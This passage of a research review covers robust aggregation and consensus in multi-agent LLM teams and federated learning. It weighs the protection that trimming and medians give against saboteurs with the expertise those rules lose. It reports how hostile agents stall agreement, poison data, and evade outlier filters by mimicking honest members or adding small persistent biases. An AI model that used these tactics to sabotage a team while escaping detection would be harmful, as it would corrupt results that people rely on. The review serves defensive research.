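For the generals to agree on a common list, each must pass on an opinion in this way, so seven generals would send 1,092 messages. Later algorithms need far less communication. *Partial Synchrony for Free* (2024) presents one whose communication grows with the square of the number of members, which is the slowest growth possible.

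Lost expertise is not among these drawbacks because the theory does not model differences in skill. In a typical application, the members are copies of one program and any honest copy's answer is as good as another's, so dropping the honest 10 along with the hostile 50 loses nothing of special value. In a team whose members differ in skill, the honest 10 might have been the best answer. Classical theory does not show that protection must sacrifice expertise, but it gives no reason to think that expertise is safe.

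### Groups that are only told to agree

These guarantees assume that every honest member follows the protocol exactly. An LLM team usually has only an instruction to reach agreement. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests how well such an instruction works when agreement is the only goal.

Each honest agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification, saw the others' proposals, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when at least two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Berdoz and colleagues counted the outcome as valid if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

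The first 600 games had no hostile agents. Each used a group of 4, 8 or 16 copies of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small language models. Only 41.6% of the games ended in valid agreement. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller one in 15.8%. The success rate also fell as groups grew, from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

When there were no hostile agents, a simple rule would have solved the game. All the agents saw the same list of numbers, so if each had adopted the lowest, they would have agreed after one exchange on a number that one of them had started with. The prompt's instructions were to look at what most others were proposing and help the group converge, which gives the agents no common way to choose when most of the initial numbers are different.

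Warning agents about possible hostile members also made agreement harder, even when there were none. When the prompt for Qwen3-14B included such a warning, valid agreement fell from 75.4% to 59.1%, and groups took about twice as long to converge.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B, playing 25 games per setting. Success fell further, mostly because the groups ran out of time. The honest agents rarely stopped with different numbers or settled on an invalid one. But the prompt told the hostile agents to prevent agreement and counted a missed deadline as a win for them. They had no target number to steer the group towards, so the games don't show whether hostile agents could corrupt an LLM team's answer if they tried.

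The stopping rule also helped the hostile agents. With three or four of them, the game needed eight votes to stop, so if they refused, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round. But the hostile agents had to send the same message to everyone, which weakened them. Berdoz and colleagues tested only this one hostile strategy and two sizes of one model family.

Simulations in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) also suggest that a few members that never change their minds may be enough to prevent agreement, even if they have no plan to stall. Dhayalkar measured how eight small models change their confidence in a claim after hearing from a peer, then used these responses to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. Some agents stayed 95% confident in the claim throughout. Raising their share to 10% moved the population's final average confidence by at most 0.15,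 but with Llama-3.1-8B it cut the share of runs that reached consensus from 100% to zero.

The teams in the study by Pappu and colleagues could not stall in this way, because their procedure always ended in a vote. A saboteur who kept the members from agreeing would have split the vote rather than made the team miss a deadline.

Dhayalkar also found that LLM agents can break the condition on which the proof by Dolev and colleagues relies. In approximate agreement, a member's new value always lies within the range of honest values from the previous round. Depending on the model, the LLM agents moved outside the range between their own confidence and the peer's in 22% to 68% of exchanges. Part of this was drift that also occurred without any message from a peer, and allowing for it lowered the figures to 4% to 38%. In groups of twelve real agents, some models ended up believing false claims.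 Groups of Gemma-3-4B finished with an average confidence of 0.79 in them, with no hostile member present. Exchanging and revising views therefore doesn't guarantee range validity in an LLM team.

Ordinary code can help agents agree when instructing them to agree is not enough. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a still smaller model. Classical theory allows for up to seven hostile agents in such a group, but in one set of tests with two hostile agents, the honest agents agreed in only one of ten games. When a program dropped the lowest and highest proposals before each agent saw the list, as in approximate agreement, they agreed in all ten. In another set, dropping six values from each end raised agreement from 60% to 100% even without hostile agents. The hostile agents pushed towards the ends of the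 scale, where the filter removes proposals. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer adversary could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest range.

Some models agree much more readily without such help. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to settle who would pursue which goal. Agents using five of the seven models tested resolved over 90% of their conflicts at the first attempt. Most of those conflicts involved only two agents, which makes agreement easier. High agreement did not mean the agents had ranked the goals well to begin with. The two Llama models did worse than a simple program that used no language model.

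More capable agents can design agreement protocols. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a library of known protocols and tools for checking proofs. In about 24 hours, the agents designed and implemented a new protocol and proved that its design was safe. The protocol handles crashes and network failures but not hostile members, and the proof does not cover liveness. A team could run a protocol of this kind as ordinary software and use its language models only to propose answers. Reaching agreement would then no longer depend on how the models interpret an instruction to agree.

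## Why a rule that counts positions cannot tell an expert from a saboteur

Medians and trimmed means limit how far a hostile member can move the result, but they use only the positions of the members' answers.

The argument that such rules must sacrifice expertise has four steps:

1. An expert among non-experts often gives an answer far from everyone else's, especially when the non-experts share a mistake.
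2. A saboteur often does so too, because a distant answer can do more damage.
3. A rule whose only input is an anonymous list of answers must return the same result whenever the list is the same.
4. If an expert and a saboteur can produce the same list, the rule therefore cannot follow the one and ignore the other.

The third step holds for any rule, however sophisticated, whose only input is the members' positions. The first two steps are claims about how members behave, and how often they are true determines how often the problem arises.

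### One list with two explanations

Suppose four members report 4, 5, 6 and 13. The mean is 7. The median is 5.5, and so is the trimmed mean that drops one report from each end. The truth could be 13 if the fourth member is an expert and the others share a mistake, or 5 if the fourth member is a saboteur.

| Rule | Answer | Error if the truth is 13 | Error if the truth is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the outlier | 13 | 0 | 8 |
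| Mean | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Median or trimmed mean | 5.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

The two errors add up to 8 in every row. No rule can bring the total lower, because the two possible truths are 8 apart. A designer can only choose how to split the error between the two cases. An answer of 9 would limit the error to 4 in both, which is the smallest worst-case error any rule can guarantee.

The best answer depends on *p*, the probability that the outlier is right, and on how the designer measures error. With absolute error, an answer *a* between 5 and 13 has an expected error of *p*(13 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(*a* − 5). Raising *a* by one unit changes the expected error by 1 − 2*p*. The best answer is therefore 5 when *p* is below one half and 13 when it is above, and a compromise is never better than both extremes.

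Squared error penalises large mistakes more heavily, so the best answer is a compromise, the weighted average 13*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 8*p*, where *p* is the chance that the outlier is right. The plain mean of 7 is best only if that chance is one in four, and the median of 5.5 only if it is one in sixteen. The mean has a lower expected squared error than the median whenever *p* is above about 16%.

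Compromising with the expert is therefore sensible when a team's members can't tell who is right and a near miss is much better than a large error. It becomes wasteful when the team has good evidence about who the expert is, or when the question has no useful middle answer.

The four numbers do not determine *p*. If experts produce such a list on 10% of a team's tasks and saboteurs on 5%, *p* is two thirds, but if those rates are 2% and 6%, *p* is one quarter. The designer has to estimate the rates from something other than the list.

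### The best rule when honest members are equally skilled

Within these limits, trimming can be the best possible rule. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, studied questions whose answer is either 0 or 1. Each honest member reports the answer that its evidence favours. The hostile members, a share γ of the team, know the truth and all the honest reports, and they can coordinate. The rule uses the reports to estimate the probability that the answer is 1.

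Guo and Kong judge a rule by its regret, which is its expected error minus that of an ideal observer. This observer receives only the honest reports and knows exactly how they relate to the truth. Under absolute error (L1 loss), the trimmed mean has the smallest worst-case regret, provided γ is not too large. With *k* hostile members, the trimmed mean drops the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and averages the rest.

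If each honest member is wrong with probability *e*, the worst-case regret is

*e*(1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ) = *e* + *e*γ/(1 − 2γ)

The regret is *e* even without hostile members, because honest members' errors may be related in ways that the ideal observer can exploit and the rule cannot. Suppose *e* is 0.2. The regret is then 0.20 with no hostile members, 0.225 when they make up a tenth of the team, and 0.30 when they make up a quarter. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand and honest members are equally reliable whichever is correct, the regret reaches 0.5 at a hostile share of 37.5%. Beyond that share, the best rule ignores the reports. As with the median's bias, the regret depends on the hostile share and not on the size of the team.

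For a team of four with one hostile member, this trimmed mean is equivalent in expectation to a majority vote with ties broken at random, the procedure that ended the discussions in the experiments by Pappu and colleagues. If the reports split three to one, dropping one from each end leaves two reports, both for the majority's answer. If they split evenly, the result is one half, which is the expected value of a random tie-break. Under the conditions just described, the vote is optimal if each honest member is right at least two thirds of the time.

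However, Guo and Kong's result assumes that all honest members are equally accurate, so it identifies the best way to protect a team of equals but doesn't address the loss of expertise. Their extension of the rule to questions with more than two answers removes *k* votes from each option, then picks one of the remaining votes at random. Suppose *k* is 1, three of four members choose B and the fourth chooses D. D then has no votes left, so a lone expert who chose it would have no influence.

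Guo and Kong also considered teams in which some members know the answer and others know nothing. Suppose a team of 100 faces a yes-or-no question with even odds. One expert knows the answer and reports it with certainty, 98 honest members report 50%, and a saboteur reports the opposite of the expert with equal certainty. Whichever answer is true, the rule receives one report of 0%, one of 100% and 98 of 50%, so it can do no better than answer 50%. An ideal observer would be right every time.

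Adding more uninformed members does not improve this result. For a question with *m* possible answers, *m* − 1 saboteurs are enough to leave the team with no better option than a uniform guess. Guo and Kong explain that adversaries "can always imitate an important expert". Their bounds on regret under squared error grow with how much *k* members' reports can change the ideal observer's answer, so one saboteur can do more damage to a team that depends more on one member.

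### The same problem in machine learning

A similar problem arises in federated learning, which trains one model on data held in several places. A server sends the current model to workers, such as hospitals. Each worker proposes a change based on its own data, and the server combines the proposals. A worker with unusual data resembles an expert, because it may have information the others lack and its proposals may look odd.

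*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that one Byzantine worker can force any result from any linear rule that gives every worker a non-zero weight, so all such rules are as fragile as the mean. Giving that worker a weight of zero would stop the attack, but the paper notes that the server would first have to detect which worker is Byzantine.

"Machine Learning with Adversaries: Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent" proposes the Krum rule, which selects the proposal closest to its nearest neighbours. Krum never selects a lone distant proposal. This is reasonable under the paper's assumption that honest proposals are independent draws from the same distribution, because an honest worker with an unusual proposal then has no special knowledge.

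*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) dropped that assumption. It points out that a strange proposal may be an attack or "a valuable source of specialized data", and that the server cannot tell which. It proves that some error is then unavoidable. If a share δ of the workers is Byzantine and the honest proposals have variance ζ² around their mean, the squared error is at least of order δζ², however long the training lasts.

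A simple case shows where this bound comes from. Suppose a share δ of the workers propose *d* and the rest propose 0. If everyone is honest, the server should use the mean, δ*d*. If the minority is Byzantine, it should use 0. Its answer must be the same in both cases, so it is wrong by at least δ*d*/2 in one of them. When everyone is honest, the proposals have variance ζ² = δ(1 − δ)*d*², so the squared error is at least δ²*d*²/4 ≥ δζ²/4.

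The server here tries to estimate the average of the honest proposals, which gives an unusual worker no more weight than any other. With reports of 4, 5, 6 and 13, the target is 7 if everyone is honest and 5 if the worker reporting 13 is hostile. An LLM team whose outlier is an expert may need to adopt 13 itself, so ignoring the outlier can cause a larger error than it would for the server.

### What protection costs when nobody attacks

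Karimireddy and colleagues also trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 20 honest workers and no attackers. When all workers had similar data, averaging reached 98.8% accuracy and the median 97.7%. When the workers' data differed and some digits were rare, averaging still reached 98.8%, but the median fell to 80.4%. With the median, the model in effect learned only the most common digits, because the workers with rare ones were always outvoted.

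*On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) proves that a rule's worst-case error without attackers grows with the number of attackers it can withstand. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) extends this to cases where some attackers are present, but fewer than the rule was designed to withstand. If the rule guards against *g* attackers among *n* workers and *f* are present, the smallest achievable worst-case error is proportional to *g*/(*n* − *f* − *g*) times the variance among honest workers.

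Under the definition of robustness that Chen and colleagues use, a rule must return exactly the value that *n* − *g* members report whenever those members agree, even if the other *g* members are honest. In a team of four that guards against one hostile member, reports of 5, 5, 5 and 13 must therefore produce 5, so a lone expert has no influence on the result when the other three members agree.

Chen and colleagues measured the downside in an image-recognition task with ten categories and 16 workers. They varied how many reports the trimmed mean dropped from each end.

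| Reports dropped from each end | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

(Accuracy; guessing would give 10%.)

Without trimming, four attackers reduced the model to guessing. Trimming prevented this. When there were no attackers, trimming lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points if the workers had similar data, but by 17 to 22 points if their data were very different. Trimming therefore harms a team of near-copies less than a team whose members know different things, which has more reason to work as a team.

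These experiments divided the data artificially, whereas *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) used data from real groups of four to six hospitals or regions, close in size to many LLM teams. Median-type rules consistently gave the least influence to the most atypical members. In a group of six centres diagnosing skin lesions, one of the most atypical was also the largest, with 53% of the training images. The median gave it 0.48 times the influence of an equal share. Even with no attacker, accuracy averaged over the types of lesion fell from 49.6% with equal averaging to 44.3% with the median.

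Malkani also separated two kinds of harm when a valuable member turns hostile. When the largest skin centre attacked a group that used the median, accuracy fell by 7.5 points because the group lost the centre's honest data, and by a further 3.8 points because of the attack itself. A test that compares a team containing a saboteur with a fully honest one measures both effects together, so readers may blame the rule for a loss that would have occurred if the member had left.

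Robust rules don't always reduce accuracy, however. In Malkani's group of four hospitals treating heart disease, the median was 72.8% accurate even without attackers, compared with 70.9% for equal averaging. In all three groups, centred clipping either barely reduced accuracy or improved it. This rule pulls distant proposals towards a reference point and then averages all the proposals, so an outlier loses only some of its influence. Someone still has to choose the reference point and how far a proposal may lie from it.

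Another remedy is to average proposals in small random groups before applying the robust rule, so that unusual honest workers are no longer isolated. Groups of two raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% in the digit experiment by Karimireddy and colleagues. But one hostile worker spoils its whole group's average, and a team of four has only two groups, so the remaining group cannot outvote the spoiled one.

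Full protection is possible only when members' knowledge overlaps. According to *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021), a group can recover exactly what its honest members would have chosen together if and only if their knowledge has a property called 2*f*-redundancy. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) explains that this property means any *n* − 2*f* honest members are enough to determine the answer. In a team of four that guards against one hostile member (*n* = 4, *f* = 1), any two honest members must therefore know enough together. A team in which only one expert knows a crucial fact fails this condition. Giving a second member the same fact may not be enough, since the other two could still lack it.

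Averaging can even be safer than robust rules when attacks are weak. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) considers attackers who corrupt only the labels in some workers' data, such as by labeling pictures of cats as dogs. If honest workers' data differ enough from one another, the mean withstands this attack better than the leading robust rules. This result is the closest parallel in machine learning to the claim that LLM teams resist sabotage by blending views, and it depends on the same kind of limit on what the saboteur can do.

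### When experts are not outliers

The first step of the argument depends on the pattern of the non-experts' errors. In the earlier team, the expert's error has a variance of 1 and the other three members' errors each have a variance of 9. If all the errors are independent, normal and centred on the truth, the expert gives the highest or lowest answer only about 30% of the time. If all four members were equally skilled, each would do so half the time. The expert is usually near the middle because the others scatter on both sides of the truth, so a median tends to keep the expert's answer.

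Now suppose the three non-experts share a misconception that raises all their answers by 6. The expert gives the lowest answer about 92% of the time, so trimming almost always removes it. An expert is therefore most likely to look like a saboteur when the other members are all wrong in the same direction, which is also when the team most needs an expert.

Whether a member is an outlier also depends on what the rule measures. *FUSE* (2026) examines a form of federated learning that gives more influence to the workers whose data the model fits worst. A filter based on the size of each proposal rejected 61% to 69% of hostile submissions, but also 22% to 36% of honest submissions from those workers. A filter designed to be largely unaffected by the extra influence rejected 86% to 99.8% of the hostile submissions and at most 9.7% of the honest ones. The second filter could separate the two groups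 better because it used a measure other than size, which a rule cannot do if each member submits only a single number.

### When saboteurs are not outliers

A saboteur gains nothing from an extreme answer when the team takes the median. If the honest reports are 4, 5 and 6, adding an unremarkable 6 raises the median from 5 to 5.5, and adding 13 does the same. Extreme answers help a saboteur mainly when the team takes the mean, which a 6 raises from 5 to 5.25 and a 13 raises to 7.

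*Fairis* (2026) notes that Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all assume malicious proposals are statistical outliers, but that attackers can design proposals that are not. In one of Malkani's tests on the heart hospitals, the attacker stayed one standard deviation from the honest average. Accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital barely changed with equal averaging but fell by 9.5 points with the median.

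An attacker can also copy an honest worker exactly. Karimireddy and colleagues had five of 25 workers copy one honest worker, in effect giving it six votes. When the workers' data differed, averaging still reached 92.7% accuracy, while the median reached 64.3% and Krum 37.3%. A filter that judged workers only by what they sent could not have removed the copies without also removing the honest original.

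If saboteurs keep their answers close to those of honest members, an outlier is more likely to be an honest member with unusual knowledge, so discarding it is more likely to lose expertise and less likely to stop an attack. But if the rule then began to trust outliers, saboteurs would again benefit from giving extreme answers. The probability *p* that an outlier is right therefore depends partly on the rule itself.

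### When members are not anonymous

The third step fails if the rule can use information beyond a single anonymous list of answers, such as a track record. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows that attackers can cause great harm by adding a small bias in every round, even if each proposal looks ordinary. As part of the remedy, each worker sends a running average of its proposals. Random errors from honest workers then largely cancel, while a persistent bias remains and becomes easier to detect.

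This works less well if different members are hostile at different times. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) describes a simulation in which three workers took turns as the attacker. The running averages carried the bias of former attackers into later rounds, and training drifted away from the best solution. A good record is also weak evidence that a member will be honest on the next task if it has a reason to lie.

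LLM teams can also use their members' reasons, which are plentiful. A member that reports 13 can show its calculation, and the others may be able to check it even if they could not have produced it. Suppose *p* starts at one quarter. If an expert's calculation passes the check 90% of the time and a saboteur's passes 30% of the time, a pass raises *p* to one half. Under squared error, the best answer then rises from 7 to 9. Under absolute error, any further evidence in the outlier's favour would make 13 the best answer.

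The check helps only to the extent that those two pass rates differ. If a saboteur can invent a calculation that passes 90% of the time, *p* stays at one quarter, and the team knows no more than it did from the four numbers.

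## How LLM teams handle a member who knows more

LLM teams can judge expertise from more than a list of answers, because members can explain themselves and a designer can tell the team whom to trust. Pappu and colleagues tested whether teams use such evidence. In their ranking tasks, teams lost much of the expert's advantage even when every member knew who the expert was. Teams lost less on standard benchmarks, and the size of the loss depends heavily on what the team is compared with.

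### Ranking tasks with a planted expert

The Moon task and a similar one called Lost at Sea each ask for a ranking of 15 survival items. The error is the total number of places by which the items are out of position, compared with a reference ranking from NASA or the US Coast Guard. A perfect ranking scores 0, a random one about 75 on average, and an exact reversal 112. The expert had the official reasoning but had to work out the order itself, so it also made mistakes.

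In a task called Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates. Every member sees facts that point to the wrong order, and only the expert also sees the facts that correct it. A random ranking has an average error of 5.

The teams consisted of four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, four copies of GPT-4o-mini, or two of each. Both are small models from 2024. In one condition, nobody told the team who the expert was. In another, a prompt named the expert and told everyone to start from the expert's complete ranking, to change it only for a clear reason, and to avoid compromising or averaging.

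| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

(Average ranking error; lower is better.)

On the Moon task, teams that knew who their expert was had 69% more error than the expert alone. Naming the expert made no measurable difference on either survival task, so failing to identify the expert was not the non-experts' problem there. Naming the expert did help on Student Body President, where teams that weren't told who the expert was did no better than chance.

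The loss almost vanished in teams of four experts, so discussion alone does not explain it. Averaging would also predict this result, since combining four nearly identical rankings gives nearly the same ranking.

Pappu and colleagues also divided the expert's information among the four members. On the Moon task, these teams had an error of 29.4 even when members knew who held which facts, compared with 15.9 for one agent with all the facts. That agent was not on the team, so the gap includes any failure to share information as well as any failure to defer.

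Stronger instructions removed much of the loss. The researchers searched for a better way to name the expert using GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that work best. On the Moon task, the error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, two thirds of the way to the 13.6 the expert achieved alone in those runs. The winning prompt told members that the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly. The models could therefore largely defer to the expert, but a designer who knows the expert well enough to write that prompt could skip the discussion and use the expert's answer.

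Pappu and colleagues also compared teams of two, four and eight, each with one expert. The gap between the team's error and the expert's grew with team size on all three tasks, whether or not the prompt named the expert. The correlations between size and gap ranged from 0.32 to 0.59, so size accounted for roughly 10% to 35% of the variation in the gap between runs. Pappu and colleagues call this expertise dilution and suggest that it comes from pressure to accommodate more views and the difficulty of coordinating a longer conversation. However, the share of non-experts also rose with team size, from a half in teams of two to seven eighths in teams of eight. Comparing a team of four that has one expert with a team of eight that has two would show whether size matters by itself.

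### Five benchmarks and the choice of yardstick

For the benchmark tests, Pappu and colleagues built each team from four different models, mostly larger and newer than those in the ranking tasks. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SimpleQA (short factual questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many disciplines) and MATH-500 (mathematics). The expert on a question was a model that had answered it correctly before the discussion. If several had, the researchers picked one at random, and if none had, they picked the model with the highest accuracy on the whole benchmark.

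| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team, expert not named | Best single model | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

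(Accuracy in per cent, on 100 questions per benchmark.)

The paper's headline loss of 6.3% to 41.1% is the gap between teams that did not know who the expert was and the last column, the accuracy of a team that always picked a correct member whenever it had one. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the team scored 28.0 and perfect selection would have scored 47.5, a relative shortfall of 41.1%. The paper's conclusion says these losses occur "even when told who the expert is", but the same calculation for teams that did know gives 3.7% to 24.2%.

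Perfect selection is also a standard no real team could reach, because it gives credit for lucky guesses. If four agents guess at random on a four-option question, at least one will be right 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴), but no method of choosing among their answers could be right more than 25% of the time. The same problem arose earlier with whichever of four equally skilled estimators happened to be closest.

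Research on human groups uses more modest standards. *The environment matters* lists three: the average individual, the most competent of the same number of people working separately, and a statistical pool of their answers. The LLM teams beat their average member on every benchmark, by 9 to 13 percentage points. Without knowing who the expert was, they scored 0.5 to 2 points below their best single model on four benchmarks, well within the sampling error for 100 questions. The loss was substantial only on MATH-500, at 10.5 points, where the team was four small, older models with individual accuracies from 33.5% to 73.5%. Other discussion formats did better on that benchmark, with debate reaching 70% and a version in which agents could decline to speak reaching 71%.

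Team discussion was more accurate than a plain vote among the same four models on all five benchmarks. The difference was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5 answered 29% of questions correctly and the other three members between 12.5% and 15%. Voting scored 14%, while discussion scored 28%, almost as high as GPT-5 alone. Choi and colleagues had found that debate added nothing to a vote, but their teams consisted of identical models. When one member is much better than the rest, discussion can preserve expertise that a vote would lose.

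Naming the expert raised accuracy further, and these teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, by 1.5 to 8 points. The comparison favours the team, because the researchers used the answer key to identify the expert on each question, which nobody could do in practice. A team that repeated the named expert's answer would have matched the last column.

Still, these gains complicate the conclusion of Pappu and colleagues that teams fail mainly at using expertise and much less at identifying it. On GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, a prompt that only named one agent as the relative expert on the topic closed 55% and 75% of the gap between the uninformed team and perfect selection. On the other three benchmarks, GEPA had strengthened the prompt, so the effect of naming the expert is harder to isolate. The MATH-500 team included both models from the ranking tasks, so the age of those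 models cannot fully explain why naming the expert did so little for the survival rankings. The form of the answer may matter more, since a member either accepts the expert's solution to a mathematics problem or doesn't, but can accept most of a 15-item ranking and still bargain over the rest.

### What the members said to one another

Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the turns in about 30 conversations per task to find out why teams with a named expert fell short on the ranking tasks. The labels marked whether a non-expert deferred to the expert or proposed a compromise that combined members' views, and whether an expert held its position or gave way. In Lost at Sea, for example, an expert gave way by moving a radio from fourth place to sixth after a non-expert objected. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels. The researchers then correlated how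 often each behaviour occurred with the gap between the team's error and the expert's.

| Behaviour | NASA Moon | Lost at Sea | Student Body President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert defers | −0.44* | −0.06 | −0.68* |
| Non-expert proposes a compromise | 0.55* | 0.18 | 0.69* |
| Expert holds its position | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57* |
| Expert gives way | 0.58* | 0.16 | 0.61* |

(Positive values mean that teams with more of the behaviour fell further short of their expert. Asterisks mark statistically significant correlations.)

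On two of the tasks, teams did better when non-experts deferred and worse when they sought a compromise. Concessions by the expert were about as strongly associated with poor results as the non-experts' compromises were. On Lost at Sea, none of the correlations was significant, although teams fell short of their expert by about as much as on the Moon task.

These correlations don't establish that compromise caused the losses. The coders labelled only turns in which members discussed a disagreement with the expert, so teams whose non-experts disagreed more with the expert at the start had more occasions to compromise. Because of that initial disagreement, these teams might also have ended with worse rankings even if nobody had proposed a middle position. Researchers could test whether compromise causes losses by preventing it in some teams, for instance by letting members only accept or reject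 the expert's position on each item. The hypothesis that training for helpfulness makes models tend to compromise also remains untested.

A member's expressions of agreement are also a poor guide to whether it has changed its answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), committees of two or three models discussed 50 questions of political and social opinion. When the instructions asked for a friendly tone, members reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the models, compared with 10% to 19% when the instructions asked for a hostile tone. But in 92% to 97% of comparisons, members ended with the option they had chosen before the debate. These questions have no right answer, and members who already agreed had no reason to switch, so the result doesn't show that models ignore experts. It does mean that counting polite compromises is no substitute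 for comparing each member's answer before and after it hears the expert.

### A model of averaging, with one member who never moves

Sociologists and mathematicians have models that state precisely what averaging in a discussion would involve. In the DeGroot model, each member's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a pull towards the opinion the member started with. As *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) sets it out, the update for member *i* is

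*y*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − θᵢ) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *y*ⱼ(*t*) + θᵢ *y*ᵢ(0)

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that member *i* gives to member *j*, and each member's weights add up to 1. The number θᵢ measures how stubborn member *i* is. At θᵢ = 0 the member follows the DeGroot rule, and at θᵢ = 1 it never changes its position.

Suppose an expert with θ = 1 faces three members with θ = 0 who give all four opinions equal weight. In each round, the three adopt the mean of the four current opinions, which cuts their average distance from the expert's opinion by a quarter. After four rounds, they have moved 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%, of the way to the expert's opinion.

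| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled towards the expert | 25% | 44% | 58% | 68% |

If the expert averages like everyone else, every member adopts the team's mean after one round and stays there, only 25% of the way from the others' average to the expert's original opinion. In this model, an expert who holds firm has far more influence than one who compromises, and enough rounds would bring the others all the way to the expert's opinion. Any other member who holds firm would have the same influence, even if that member is wrong.

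The calculation assumes that all members update at once, but in the teams of Pappu and colleagues, members spoke in turn. If each member adopts the current mean on its turn, the three move about 78% of the way on average.

Averaging also predicts that an expert's influence weakens as the team grows. If the expert never changes position and all members update simultaneously, the non-expert in a team of two moves 94% of the way to the expert's position in four rounds, while the seven non-experts in a team of eight move only 41% of the way. Pappu and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, although many other explanations would also predict that direction.

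The size of the loss on the Moon task is harder to explain if the expert never moves. Let *N* be the average error of the non-experts before the discussion. If they move 68% of the way to an expert whose error is about 15, their blended positions have an error of at most 0.68 × 15 + 0.32*N*. (This uses the average positions without turning them back into a ranking.) To reach the observed 25.4, *N* would have to be about 48, nearly two thirds of the error of a random ranking. With turn-taking, it would have to be more than 60. Unless the non-experts' first rankings were that poor, they gave the expert less weight than they would have by simply averaging with an expert who held firm. Judging from the conversations, one reason may be that many experts did not hold firm. The non-experts may also have stayed partly attached to their own first rankings, which the model would represent with a θ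 above zero.

The final vote doesn't average the members' rankings any further. If members vote on whole rankings and all four finish with different ones, the random tie-break picks one of them unchanged.

On multiple-choice questions, members can average only their confidence in each option, which can favour the expert. Suppose an expert gives a 90% probability to option B, while three non-experts each give 40% to D and 30% to B. A majority vote would choose D, but B has the higher average probability, at 45% compared with about 31% for D, so averaging would choose the expert's answer. Averaging loses an expert's precision when the answer is a number or a ranking, but on multiple-choice questions it can preserve a correct minority answer that a vote would reject, if the expert is confident and the non-experts are hesitant.

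### Whether LLM discussions follow the model

Several groups tested these models in 2026 by asking agents to report a probability for each possible answer after every round. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) did this with six language models in teams of four to eight. One member had instructions to defend a wrong answer throughout, so the set-up resembles the calculation above with an immovable member. The Friedkin–Johnsen model accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' beliefs over ten rounds. When fitted only to the rounds through round seven, it predicted the last three with an *R*² of 0.77 to 0.97.

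Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, also obtained a close fit in teams of five agents, with a mean squared error of about 0.002. But the weights that fitted best, and so each member's influence, changed from one question to the next. The teams usually reached consensus. The members who gained influence tended to be stubborn and, above all, more confident than the others. More competent members also tended to gain influence, which would help explain how the team led by GPT-5 could come close to GPT-5's own accuracy.

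This kind of shifting influence can help or harm a team. Bause and colleagues prove that a team beats its best single member when two gains together exceed the loss from following the wrong members. One gain comes from different members being best on different questions, and the other from combining diverse beliefs. If confident members are often wrong, the loss can exceed the two gains combined.

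A flexible model can fit well without describing the true mechanism, and the version that Bause and colleagues used has 25 free parameters per question for a team of five. The measure of fit also matters, because beliefs often change little between rounds, so a model that predicted no change could still account for much of the variation in their levels.

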